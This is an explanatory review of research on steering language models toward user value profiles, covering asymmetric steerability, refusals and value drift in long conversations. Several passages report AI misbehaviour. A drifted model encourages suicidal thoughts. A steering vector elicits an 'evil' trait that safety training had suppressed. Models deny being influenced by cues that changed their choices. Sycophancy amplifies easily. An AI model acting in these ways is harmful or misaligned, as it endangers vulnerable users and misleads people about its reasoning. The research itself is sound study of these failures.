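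Instructing a model to disregard a linked value reduced the harm. For deception, the average harmfulness of the value-trained models fell from 3.43 to 2.69 out of 5 with an instruction to disregard universalism, and to 2.91 with an ordinary safety instruction. On three newer models without value training, the safety instruction worked better than the instruction to disregard a value in seven of nine comparisons. The safety instruction is also the better choice for a personalized system, because a model that disregards universalism would fail to follow the values of a user who ranks it first.

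In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found side effects in eight models trained on conversational values such as honesty and humour. Models trained on empathy, honesty or legality and given a matching system message refused more harmful requests. Models trained and prompted for creativity refused fewer, even compared with those trained and prompted for violence or deception. Schwartz counts creating as part of self-direction, so a profile that puts independence first may need extra safety tests. Every value also made the models more validating, which could lead them to encourage the woman whatever she proposed. Scores on general knowledge and maths barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects.

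### Refusals

Kim and colleagues found that models refused more often as targets became more negative, with the most refusals at −2 and few at positive targets. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss refused relatively often, while Grok 4 rarely did. Most models refused less often when the prompt conveyed the values through sample texts instead of a direct description.

Refusals varied most for universalism and benevolence. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 both resisted negative targets on these values. When told to reject the well-being of people close to it, Claude declined the role, while Phi-4 accepted it but suggested splitting the money between a charity and a luxury. An average intensity score can hide this difference. Developers should count refusals separately, because a refusal requires changing the request or the product's rules, while a half-hearted answer may only need a clearer prompt.

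### Checking a combined profile

A developer can check a combined profile in three stages, asking the same questions at each stage and scoring every answer on every value, including values the profile doesn't mention. Suppose the woman's prompt gives high priority to security and achievement, and low priority to freedom of action and stimulation.

The first stage is to steer each value alone and compare the answers with the default ones. If the prompt for achievement doesn't raise achievement, combining it with others is unlikely to help. This stage also shows the side effects of steering each value. Abootorabi and colleagues organize such results in a grid, with a row for each steered value and a column for each measured one. They subtract the row and column averages, because some prompts move every value and some values rise whatever the prompt. This leaves the effect of steering one particular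 value on another.

The second stage steers each pair and calculates, for every measured value,

interaction = change with both − change with the first alone − change with the second alone

Suppose the security prompt raises the security score by 4 and the achievement prompt lowers it by 1. If their effects simply add, the two prompts together should raise the score by 3. If they raise it by only 1, the interaction is −2, and the prompts interfere. Before concluding this, the developer should check that the score wasn't already close to the top of the scale, where it has little room to rise.

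The third stage tests the whole profile and then removes one value at a time. If removing achievement doesn't change the advice, that value had no effect on it, even if the overall match looks good. Orthogonality can summarize how much of the total movement was off target, but only the separate scores show which values were responsible.

Testing four values takes twelve sets of answers: one for each value, one for each of the six pairs, one for the whole profile and one for the default. Removing each value in turn adds four more. All nineteen values would require 192 sets before any removals, which is another reason to keep the list short. With Kim and colleagues' ranking method, 100 questions and ten measured values, even twelve sets take 36,000 calls to the judge. A developer might therefore start with a scorer that needs less compute and use rankings only for the pairs that seem to interfere.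 Each set should also include some harmful requests and some factual questions, since a profile can pass every test of values and still make the model less safe or less accurate.

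## Why models are easier to steer toward some values than others

Asymmetric steerability is a model's tendency to move more readily toward one side of a value trade-off than the other. For example, a steering method can work well for a user who wants security and badly for one who wants independence, even when both profiles are equally clear. Averaging results over all users can hide this asymmetry, because good results for one group offset poor results for the other.

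### Measuring the asymmetry

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, put the same choices to a model with no cue, with a cue that favours one option, and with a matching cue that favours the other. They then compare the odds, which are p / (1 − p) for an option the model chooses with probability p. Steerability toward an option is

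s = ln(odds with a push toward it) − ln(odds with no push)

Their worked example is a choice between saving young people and saving old people.

| | Chooses the young | Chooses the old |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 60% | 40% |
| Push toward the young | 80% | 20% |
| Push toward the old | 55% | 45% |

The two shifts are

s(young) = ln(80/20) − ln(60/40) = 0.98

s(old) = ln(45/55) − ln(40/60) = 0.20

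The normalized asymmetry divides the difference between the shifts by their combined size, plus 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero:

(0.20 − 0.98) / (0.20 + 0.98 + 0.01) = −0.66

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means both directions are equally easy. Here the model moves much more readily toward the young, which would be hard to predict from its mild 60/40 default.

Log-odds give more weight to steps near the ends of the scale. Going from 90 to 95 percent is a change of 0.75, while going from 50 to 55 percent is a change of only 0.20. This seems reasonable, since the step from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of exceptions.

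Blandfort and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on choices about whom to save, on BBQ (a test of social bias), and on DailyDilemmas (a set of everyday moral dilemmas). Most cues were a single sentence, such as a statement of the user's own preference, and they shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In some cases, the model's default was indistinguishable from an even split, but cues still moved it significantly more in one direction than the other in 44 percent of those rescue cases and 39 percent of those BBQ cases.

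DailyDilemmas is the closest of the three to value steering, because its cues name values. Significant asymmetry was less common there, at 18.5 percent of all cases, but some values were much easier to promote than others. A cue for patience reversed 36 percent of the choices that had gone against patience, while a cue for integrity reversed only 16 percent of those that had gone against integrity.

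### Which models and values moved

Kim and colleagues looked for similar differences in written answers. They steered ten models toward and away from 32 values, one at a time, on 500 questions. Twelve of the values were Schwartz's or close to them, and the rest were moral foundations (such as care and loyalty), duties and rights.

The answers of Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted least, especially when the models were prompted to reject a value. Even at the most negative target, their answers on benevolence and universalism stayed close to the default. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most, in both directions. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 were in between, with clear positive shifts and moderate negative ones. The order was the same when sample texts conveyed the values, but the largest shifts were smaller. Newer models from the same companies may behave differently.

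Averaged over the models, the values fell into four patterns.

| Movement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Little in either direction | Conformity, several moral foundations |
| Mostly upward | Hedonism, most of the rights |
| Mostly downward | Security |
| Both directions | Many of Schwartz's values and the duties |

Security mostly moved down because the default answers already expressed it strongly. Users who care little about security therefore depend most on the steering.

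Conformity's place in the table partly reflects the wording of the prompt, since its scores fell much further when the prompt named its two components instead of the value itself. A model can therefore seem hard to steer on a value when it is responding poorly to the way the value is described.

### Distance moved and distance to the target

Some earlier audits concluded that models are easier to steer to the political right than to the left. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* that whether this holds depends on how steering is measured. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to agree or disagree with 70 political statements, both without a persona and under twelve personas of varying extremity. They then placed the answers on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from 0 to 100. The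 table shows the average results for the most extreme economic personas.

| Persona | Distance moved from the default | Remaining distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |

Right-wing personas moved the models further than left-wing personas did, but left-wing personas brought them closer to the target. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had more room to move right. Suppose a model starts at 70 on a scale from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left). A left-wing persona might move it 22 points to 92, which is 8 points short of the target. A right-wing persona might move it 59 points to 11, which is 11 points short.

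The log-odds measure, like Kim and colleagues' gain, shows how far a prompt moves a model, but not how close the model ends up to what the user asked for. Suppose a model chooses between two options 70/30 by default, and prompting for either one makes the model choose it 90% of the time. Both groups of users are equally well served, but the log-odds shift is 1.35 for the option the model already favoured and 3.04 for the other, a normalized asymmetry of 0.38 in favour of the latter. Developers who use this measure should also report the final percentages.

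Starting points don't explain everything in this audit. On a separate scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), the models started near the middle, at about 56. The most extreme authoritarian persona moved them 49.9 points, or about 89 percent of the way to the end of the scale, while the libertarian one moved them 29.3 points, or about 67 percent of the way. Both personas moved the models in the intended direction, as Bućan and colleagues stress, but the gap is large given that the models started near the middle. The personas share a template and are similar in length, though one text could still be more forceful than the other.

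The models also had to choose one of five fixed answers to each statement. This may exaggerate how far they can be steered, since open-ended answers leave room for hedging.

### How a value can rank first and still be weak

When Zhang and colleagues told two recent models to put a single value above everything else, that value ranked first in all 20 tests, even if it had been last by default.

That result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that some values hardly change, because rank shows only the order of the values. Suppose a default answer scores 4.0 on universalism and 2.5 on power. An instruction to put power first might raise power to 3.6 and lower universalism to 3.5. Power would then rank first, but its score would still be lower than universalism's default score. Rank can also miss a change, since GPT-5.2 already put security first and no instruction could improve security's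 rank, however much it changed the text.

The two studies also used different instructions. Zhang and colleagues' instruction only promoted values, while the least steerable models in Kim and colleagues' tests were hard to steer mainly when prompted to reject a value. The models in the ranking test were also newer.

Resistance reappeared when Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to criticize each value and scored the answers from −2 (critical) to +2 (favourable).

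| Value | Average score when asked to criticize it | Models that stayed neutral or favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.79 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.57 | 10 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.24 | 5 of 10 |
| Security | +0.03 | 5 of 10 |

All ten models gave the other six of Schwartz's values negative scores. These six included power and conformity, which the models had rated slightly negatively even when prompted for a favourable view.

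Values that models protect in one task can lose priority in another. When Zhang and colleagues demanded an immediate, binding choice between two values, security gained priority and hedonism lost it in all ten models. Self-direction, which the models had defended against criticism, also tended to lose priority. For the workshop question, demanding a quick decision could by itself push the advice toward caution.

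### Starting points and ceilings

A value that a model already expresses strongly has little room to rise. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found this pattern with persona vectors for 53 traits, such as empathy, sarcasm and resourcefulness. They call a trait natural if unsteered answers score at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and barely rises, or if they can't compute a usable vector for it.

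| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models, while exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the easiest to amplify. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most five points. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically steer in the negative direction, so the audit doesn't show how easily a developer could weaken a natural trait for a user whose profile calls for less of it.

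Stronger wording doesn't always move a model closer to the end of a scale. In the political audit, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the radical left persona than under the intermediate one. Hedging doesn't explain this, because neutral answers fell from 38 percent by default to 2 percent under the radical persona. Training may have limited how far the models could be steered, or the radical persona may have been a worse prompt.

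Starting points and ceilings are only part of the explanation. In Blandfort and colleagues' experiments, the strength of the default preference accounted for at most 17 percent of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. Models moved more readily away from their default preference on BBQ, but more readily toward it in the rescue choices. The evidence on DailyDilemmas is unclear because the main text reports a correlation of −0.36 between default preference and asymmetry, while an appendix reports 0.07.

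Kim and colleagues compared steering on questions closely related to a value with steering on questions that had little to do with it. Default answers to the unrelated questions were close to neutral, which left room to shift them in either direction. If lack of room were the main obstacle, steering should have worked better on those questions, but the overall effect was about the same for both sets.

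Two models with low starting scores can also respond very differently to steering. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during a natural disaster, for *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They steered models with one persona that defends individual rights and another that defends government authority, and scored the models' written responses from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). In English, the average gap between the two personas was 3.10 points out of a maximum of 4. Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest default score, 2.27, but rose to nearly 5 with the authority persona. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 with the same persona.

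### Safety training

Models were on average most steerable in English, but Claude was less steerable in English than in Romanian or Chinese. Samway and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because Claude's safety training is most thorough in English and transfers only partly to other languages. In a related finding, *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models less convincing when they play villains and morally ambiguous characters.

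A model can resist steering without refusing, though. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 gave compromise answers, which could come from a softer kind of safety training or from a poorer understanding of the instruction. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

The most direct evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who couldn't compute a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. They instead computed it from a version someone had fine-tuned to put completing tasks above honesty and consent, then added it to the original model. At the best setting, the original model's answers scored an average of 61.6 out of 100 for evil. Safety training had apparently made the trait hard to elicit without removing it. The scores varied widely, partly because the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content and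 then changed course. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare the vector with random ones of the same size, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general.

Training against bias may also explain why some cues backfire. In Blandfort and colleagues' tests, 17.7 percent of the cues that had a significant effect in the rescue choices, and 10.5 percent of those on BBQ, moved the model opposite to the intended direction. Fairness or discrimination often came up in the models' reasoning when this happened in the rescue choices. Only 0.2 percent of cues backfired on DailyDilemmas, so the problem is probably rare when a prompt names an ordinary value rather than a social group.

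When the researchers followed up on a sample of backfires, they found that in 78 percent of cases the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Asking a model whether it followed a profile is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its answers with and without the profile.

### Training data

The models in the political audit came from seven companies but tended to change their answers to the same statements. Under the most extreme authoritarian persona, the average rank correlation between two models' changes was 0.79. A common cause seems likely, and the most obvious candidate is that the companies train on much of the same text. Bućan and colleagues point out that similar preference training, similar ways of following instructions, or training on one another's outputs could also explain the correlation.

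Some combinations of views were also hard to produce. When a persona combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, models tended to express the more familiar combinations of left with progressive and right with traditional. A churchgoing trade unionist might therefore get answers that match her economic views but not her religious ones. One would expect this if models learn from political writing which views go together.

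A similar asymmetry appears in the language a model writes in. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering a model's activations toward English worked over a wider range of settings than steering them away from English, in all eight combinations of English-centred model and second language. This result concerns language rather than values, but it fits the idea that models move most easily toward what dominated their training.

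None of these studies varied the training data, so they can't establish that the data causes the asymmetry. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments come closer, since training on opposing answers moved models further toward positions they already leaned toward. A developer who trains a model on equal numbers of examples for both poles of a value may therefore still get a model that favors one of them.

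### Judges that share the model's values

An LLM judge could make models seem harder to steer toward disliked values by scoring those values too low. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspected their judge did this with power when it rated reasoning. A judge's safety training can also prevent it from scoring some responses. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4, but it refused to score more than half of the responses, so they switched to GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models they tested. In a check of 100 responses, only four of GPT-4.1's scores differed by two or more points from those of either of two human annotators.

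Zeng and colleagues' judge, gpt-oss-20b, also scored its own answers, as Gemma 3 did in Kim and colleagues' tests. Gemma's high steerability in those tests probably isn't explained by it favouring its own answers, because it was also the most steerable model in the human-rights study, where GPT-4.1 did the scoring. Claude Sonnet 4 was hard to steer in both Kim and colleagues' tests and the human-rights study.

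Judges can't be the whole explanation either, because the asymmetry also appeared in the rescue choices, BBQ and the political statements, which all had fixed options and needed no judge. In written answers, a biased judge could still make the asymmetry look larger or smaller than it is.

### Intended and unintended resistance

Some asymmetry is desirable. In one part of BBQ, the question is which of two people fits an unflattering description, and nothing in the text favours either answer. The models chose the low-income person 68 percent of the time. A cue toward the high-income person cut this to 49 percent, while a cue toward the low-income person raised it only to 71 percent. The models were much easier to steer away from the stereotype than further into it, and a developer would have little reason to remove that difference. Claude's developer probably also intended the model's reluctance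 to endorse restrictions on human rights.

It is harder to see why anyone would want a model that can't play down conformity in career advice, or that gives worse help to users who value tradition than to users who value universalism. The same training could easily cause both this unwanted resistance to steering and the useful kind. For example, a model that has learned to reject cruelty toward friends and family may also resist a profile that merely puts strangers ahead of them.

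Because the measures don't distinguish between these cases, a developer has to decide before testing which requests the system should resist. For the other requests, the developer can write profiles in opposite pairs, such as security over independence and independence over security, and compare how close each user's answers come to the target.

Bućan and colleagues regard limits on which values a model can be steered toward as more serious than a skewed default. Whoever writes the system message can change the default. If no prompt steers the model to the target values, the developer has to fine-tune it, change its activations or choose another model.

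## Whether steering lasts through a long conversation

Most of the experiments so far score a single answer. But someone deciding whether to resign will probably discuss it with a model over many messages, asking follow-up questions and raising objections. Value drift is a change in the values a model expresses as a conversation goes on. If the drift is large, the model's advice may fit the woman's profile in its first answer but not in its tenth.

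### Steering with the user and against her

The most direct test is *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, October 2026), which ran conversations of ten turns, each made up of one user message and one answer. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, such as whether to leave a stable job or spend savings on a personal project. Another five set universalism against power, such as whether to share information that gives one's own team an advantage. Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B gave the advice, and Gemma 4 31B played the user.

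The researchers steered the advising model toward one value and told the simulated user to push for the same value or the opposite one. For comparison, they ran conversations in which only the user pushed and others in which nobody did. They compared four steering methods:

- a system message that promotes the value
- the same message with corrections, which the system inserts when a second model judges that the last answer leaned toward the opposing value
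- a steering vector of fixed strength, made from the difference between average activations
- a vector that pushes harder when the activations point away from the target value

To track the values, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and scores each of Schwartz's ten values. At each turn t, they subtracted the score for one value in the conflict from the score for the other, after putting both on a common scale. Call the difference Aₜ. Over T turns, the two measures are

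average effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

net drift = A_T − A₁

Suppose the differences over five turns are 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The average effect is 0.6, which looks like successful steering, but the net drift is −1.8. A conversation that stayed at 0.6 throughout would have the same average effect and no drift.

### The default value usually won

Without steering, the models favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. When the user pushed for a value and there was no steering, the models' answers moved toward that value. Steering toward the same value as the user had little extra effect on Qwen and the smaller Llama model.

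When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's default prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, and it made little difference whether that side was the user or the steering. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines which side prevails. This result depends partly on how they count, because they assign a case to the default side whenever the average effect has the default's sign. If the two pushes were equally strong and cancelled out, every case would count for the default side, even if the model resisted neither push.

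The averages hide some early changes. In one condition, a system message told the model to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen3-14B scored 2.10 in the first turn, but fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second and stayed there. Llama 70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

It is tempting to blame the opposing user for Qwen's fall, but the other conditions suggest otherwise.

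| Qwen3-14B, self-direction against security | Net drift |
|---|---|
| No steering, user doesn't push | −0.87 |
| No steering, user pushes for security | −1.18 |
| System message for self-direction, user agrees | −1.39 |
| System message for self-direction, user pushes for security | −1.96 |

The score fell by 1.39 even when the user agreed with the system message. The researchers wrote the first user message themselves and used it in every condition, and Qwen expressed self-direction unusually strongly in its answer. Much of the later fall is therefore a return from that high first score, and a test of the first answer alone would have overstated how strongly Qwen expresses the value.

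### Fading prompts and repetitive vectors

Steering was harder to sustain toward a value the model didn't favour. The next table shows results for the Llama models when both the steering and the user pushed toward security. Positive drift is movement back toward self-direction. An LLM judge scored coherence from 0 to 100, and unsteered answers scored about 93.

| Method | Llama 8B: net drift | Llama 8B: coherence | Llama 70B: net drift | Llama 70B: coherence |
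|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 1.25 | 92.8 | 0.89 | 92.9 |
| System message with corrections | 1.04 | 93.1 | 0.92 | 92.8 |
| Fixed vector | −0.48 | 28.5 | −0.14 | 79.3 |
| Adaptive vector | −0.37 | 74.1 | −0.14 | 84.2 |

The vectors kept the model expressing security throughout the conversation, while the effect of the prompts faded. But the prompted answers stayed fluent, and the vectors often made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. A probe can give a high score to a model that keeps repeating itself about safety, so some of the vectors' apparent stability is no use to a user.

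Whether the text collapsed depended on the direction of steering. The same Llama models stayed fluent when steered toward self-direction. In the other conflict, between universalism and power, they collapsed when steered toward universalism, the value they already favoured, but the adaptive vector toward power worked well. With the user also pushing for power, Llama 8B had a net drift of only −0.11 and a coherence score of 93.0. A vector can therefore last for ten turns without damaging the text, but a developer can't assume that the opposite vector will too.

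The probe is the main weakness of the study. It is fairly good at separating texts that express a value from texts that don't (0.82 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its scores for power had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.30 with the labels on the two models for which a breakdown is available. It was trained on standalone texts, and nobody compared its scores with people's judgments of these conversations. Because Aₜ is a difference, a change in it doesn't show whether one value rose or the other fell. The users were simulated, and all three advising models are small or old by late-2026 standards. These results are good evidence that steering can fade, but not of how quickly it fades in a current commercial model.

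### Losing a chosen value or losing the default character

Research on "persona drift" covers two problems. A model can stop following the profile, role or instruction that someone gave it. It can also lose the character its developer trained into it, usually that of a helpful and fairly reserved assistant. The woman's adviser would have only the first problem if it went back to praising independence in its usual polite tone, and only the second if it started talking like a mystic while still telling her to keep her job.

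In an early study of the first problem, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system messages, such as "Always reply in French". Within eight rounds, the model followed its own instruction much less and had begun to follow the other copy's. Newer models also drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who describes a school day to a friend. Four LLM judges rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. The average fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 after 28 messages. The fall may overstate the drift, since a student who has already described being distracted in class has less reason to bring it up again.

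In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied the second problem. They recorded three models' activations while the models played 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost, and compared the average with activations in the default character. The difference gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model is to its default. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the default when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it when simulated users discussed emotional troubles or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

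A long enough coding session can also change a model's character. For the benchmark *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (May 2026) collected 57 real sessions of developers working with coding agents. They copied a session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language is. In a new chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might answer "Python". With one long session as context, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower for assistant-like behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 3, than after meaningless filler of the same length.

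The size of this effect is uncertain. Five judges from different model families scored answers from the wider set of sessions and agreed on which models drifted more, but not on whether the average drift was positive or negative. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, so long sessions don't affect all frontier models alike. A preference for Python has little bearing on career advice, and none of these tests checked whether the models' values also changed.

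### Three explanations for the fading

One explanation is that the system message becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. A 200-token message makes up a fifth of the text after 800 tokens of conversation and a fiftieth after 9,800. If a model spread its attention evenly, the message's share of attention would shrink in the same proportion. Li and colleagues did find that attention to the system message fell over the conversation, but it dropped between turns and stayed nearly constant within each answer.

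Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the loss more directly by appending the same text to two different prompts and comparing the model's activations. After t tokens, the gap between the activations had shrunk roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of trained models. If α is 0.6, making the text ten times as long shrinks the gap to about a quarter of its size. Increasing the model's attention to the prompt could stop the decay. But these measurements used the same later text for both prompts. In a real conversation, the prompt also affects the model's first answers, which stay in the text and influence later ones.

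Declining attention to the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because steering can also fade when it doesn't depend on a prompt. *DIAL* (2026) steers activations at every token, yet its score for expressing a requested concept fell from 1.13 in the second turn to 0.69 in the tenth. That was still much better than requesting the concept once in the first message, which scored no more than 0.20 by the tenth turn. The score without steering was 0.16.

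Another explanation is that the model yields to the user. In the conversations Lu and colleagues studied, the content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the Assistant Axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just said than on its previous position.

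Some apparent yielding may come from confusion about who said what. When two models talk, each can start to echo the other. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, relabelled the conversation history for each model so that every earlier message was marked as its own or its partner's. This reduced drift in all three models they tested, and human reviewers found no echoing after the change. Ordinary chatbots already label the two sides, so the fix mainly helps people who run simulations.

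In one of the clearest reversals in the study by Liscio and colleagues, a system message and the user both pushed Llama 8B toward valuing power. Its answers moved that way for three or four turns, but by the seventh turn they favoured universalism, the model's default. Yielding to the user can't explain this change. The simulated user, which is also a prompted language model, may have contributed by pushing less hard in later turns. Still, the result suggests that default values can return even when nobody in the conversation argues for them.

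Research on conversations between models also suggests a pull toward the default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, June 2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages ended up in their own region, called an attractor, on a map of meaning and style, whatever the topic. When different models debated, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The map doesn't measure values, so these results support a pull toward the default only by analogy.

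The three explanations are compatible. As the system message loses influence, the latest user message and the model's trained habits both affect the answer more. Which of them prevails probably depends on how hard the user pushes and how strong the habits are. But long coding sessions and emotional conversations can also move a model away from its trained habits.

### Whether drift levels off

Drift that settles at some level is easier to manage than drift that keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared the next-word probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1 over eight to ten turns. The gap fluctuated around a stable level in each model instead of growing. To estimate the level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

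change = a + b × (current gap)

A negative b means that a large gap tends to shrink, and the gap stops changing on average at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so that level was 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back. But a gap that varied randomly around a fixed average would also produce a b of about −1, close to what they found for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B. The data therefore support a stable level more than a restoring force.

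Ding and colleagues also found drift at their first measurement, and it declined slightly afterwards. Qwen's score in the self-direction conversations stayed low but steady after the second turn. In the ADHD study, by contrast, symptoms were still declining after 28 messages. One difference is that a coding task or a shopping request keeps reminding the model what it is supposed to do, whereas a friendly chat about school may not. Career advice could resemble either, depending on how often the woman returns to her decision.

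Values may also drift very little. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) followed personas through repeated conversations in simulated societies and found low rates of value drift. The measure may miss some movement because it compares the first two conversations with the whole history, including those two. A larger problem was that models preserved moderate value profiles poorly, with many moving toward traditional and survival-oriented values, so a low drift rate does not show that a model matched its assigned profile in the first place.

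### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies put the lost information back into the model's context or change its activations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) instead trains models to stay in character. The percentages in the table measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the methods across studies.

| Remedy | What it preserves | Result |
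|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder at fixed points (Leins and colleagues) | Assigned persona | Decline 22% slower |
| Full persona repeated at fixed points (Leins and colleagues) | Assigned persona | Decline 35% slower |
| Specific correction when the system detects drift (Leins and colleagues) | Assigned persona | Decline 87% slower |
| Short inserted exchange (Ding and colleagues) | Default character | Close to the top score on nearly all models |
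| Limit on activations (Lu and colleagues) | Default character | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Assigned persona | Over 55% less inconsistency |

Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations, which makes theirs the best comparison of prompts. Sending a reminder or repeating the persona only after drift was detected worked no better overall than doing so on a fixed schedule. The content of the message mattered more than its timing. In the most successful condition, a second model received a list of how far each symptom had moved from its early level, then wrote a few sentences of instructions for the first model's next reply. Even so, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Because this method used the early answers as its target, it would also preserve a profile that the model had gotten wrong from the start.

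The corrections that Liscio and colleagues tested were less successful. When both sides pushed Llama 8B toward power, the corrections reduced the drift back toward universalism from 1.15 to 0.18, but they barely helped with security, possibly because the system intervened only when an answer leaned toward the opposing value. An answer that gave both values equal weight triggered no correction, so a preference for security could fade to neutrality. Comparing each answer with the strength requested in the profile would detect this.

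Simple reminders have modest effects. When Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal in the fourth and seventh turns, the average gap from GPT-4.1 shrank by 6 to 12 percent, and a judge's ratings rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The estimated long-run gap fell for Llama 8B but rose slightly for Llama 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. In older experiments by Li and colleagues, repeating the system message worked better late in a conversation than directly increasing attention to it, but took up context space. Xiang found that extra attention to instructions made models follow them more closely but also repeat them in their answers.

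The exchange Ding and colleagues inserted is only about 78 tokens long. It reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and has it practise a short, plain answer. The exchange's success on questions about preferences is unsurprising, since the reminder practically supplies the answer. On other formatting tasks, an exchange that didn't mention the model's character worked just as well. A developer could insert a similar exchange that restates a value profile, but would need to test it separately.

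The limit on activations sets a minimum position along the Assistant Axis. If the activations fall below a threshold τ, the system adds just enough of the axis to bring them back to τ, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged. The reduction of nearly 60 percent comes from prompts that try to make a model adopt a harmful character, while the evidence on gradual drift comes from a few case studies. The limit also doesn't keep security ranked above independence. ConVA does something similar for a value by applying the smallest push needed, so it would be a natural candidate for a ten-turn test.

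Abdulhai and colleagues used PPO to train simulated patients, students and chat partners. An LLM judge marked each line as consistent or inconsistent with the assigned persona, and the training rewarded consistent lines. A persona's score is the fraction of its lines marked consistent. The same method could train an adviser to follow a value profile throughout a conversation, but it would have to use many profiles, because otherwise the model might learn only one set of values.

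All these remedies could make a model keep following a profile that the user no longer accepts. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) addresses this with a system called CORE, which updates its record of the user when good evidence shows that her preferences have changed, but not when the evidence is ambiguous. CORE reduced drift in that record from 12.6 to 10.1 on the researchers' scale. For advice, distinguishing real changes from ambiguous evidence probably matters more than keeping the profile as stable as possible.

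### A test for whole conversations

A developer can test for both problems by simulating users who discuss the same decision in different ways. For a profile that puts security first, four kinds of user would cover the main cases.

| User | Example message | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Asks neutral questions | "How much would a small unit cost to rent?" | Keeps security at the requested strength |
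| Agrees with the profile | "I'd hate to lose my salary." | Doesn't become more cautious than requested |
| Argues the other side | "My brother says I'm wasting my life in that office." | Takes the argument seriously but still puts security first |
| Changes her mind | "Independence matters more to me now." | Switches to the new priority |

The developer should repeat these conversations with a profile that puts independence first, and add three unsteered sets: one with a neutral user, one with a user arguing for one side, and one with a user arguing for the other. With ten questions, five repeats and ten turns, the eleven sets produce 5,500 answers. Scoring both values with Kim and colleagues' ranking method would take 33,000 calls to the judge, so a developer might rank only the answers from the first, fifth and last turns.

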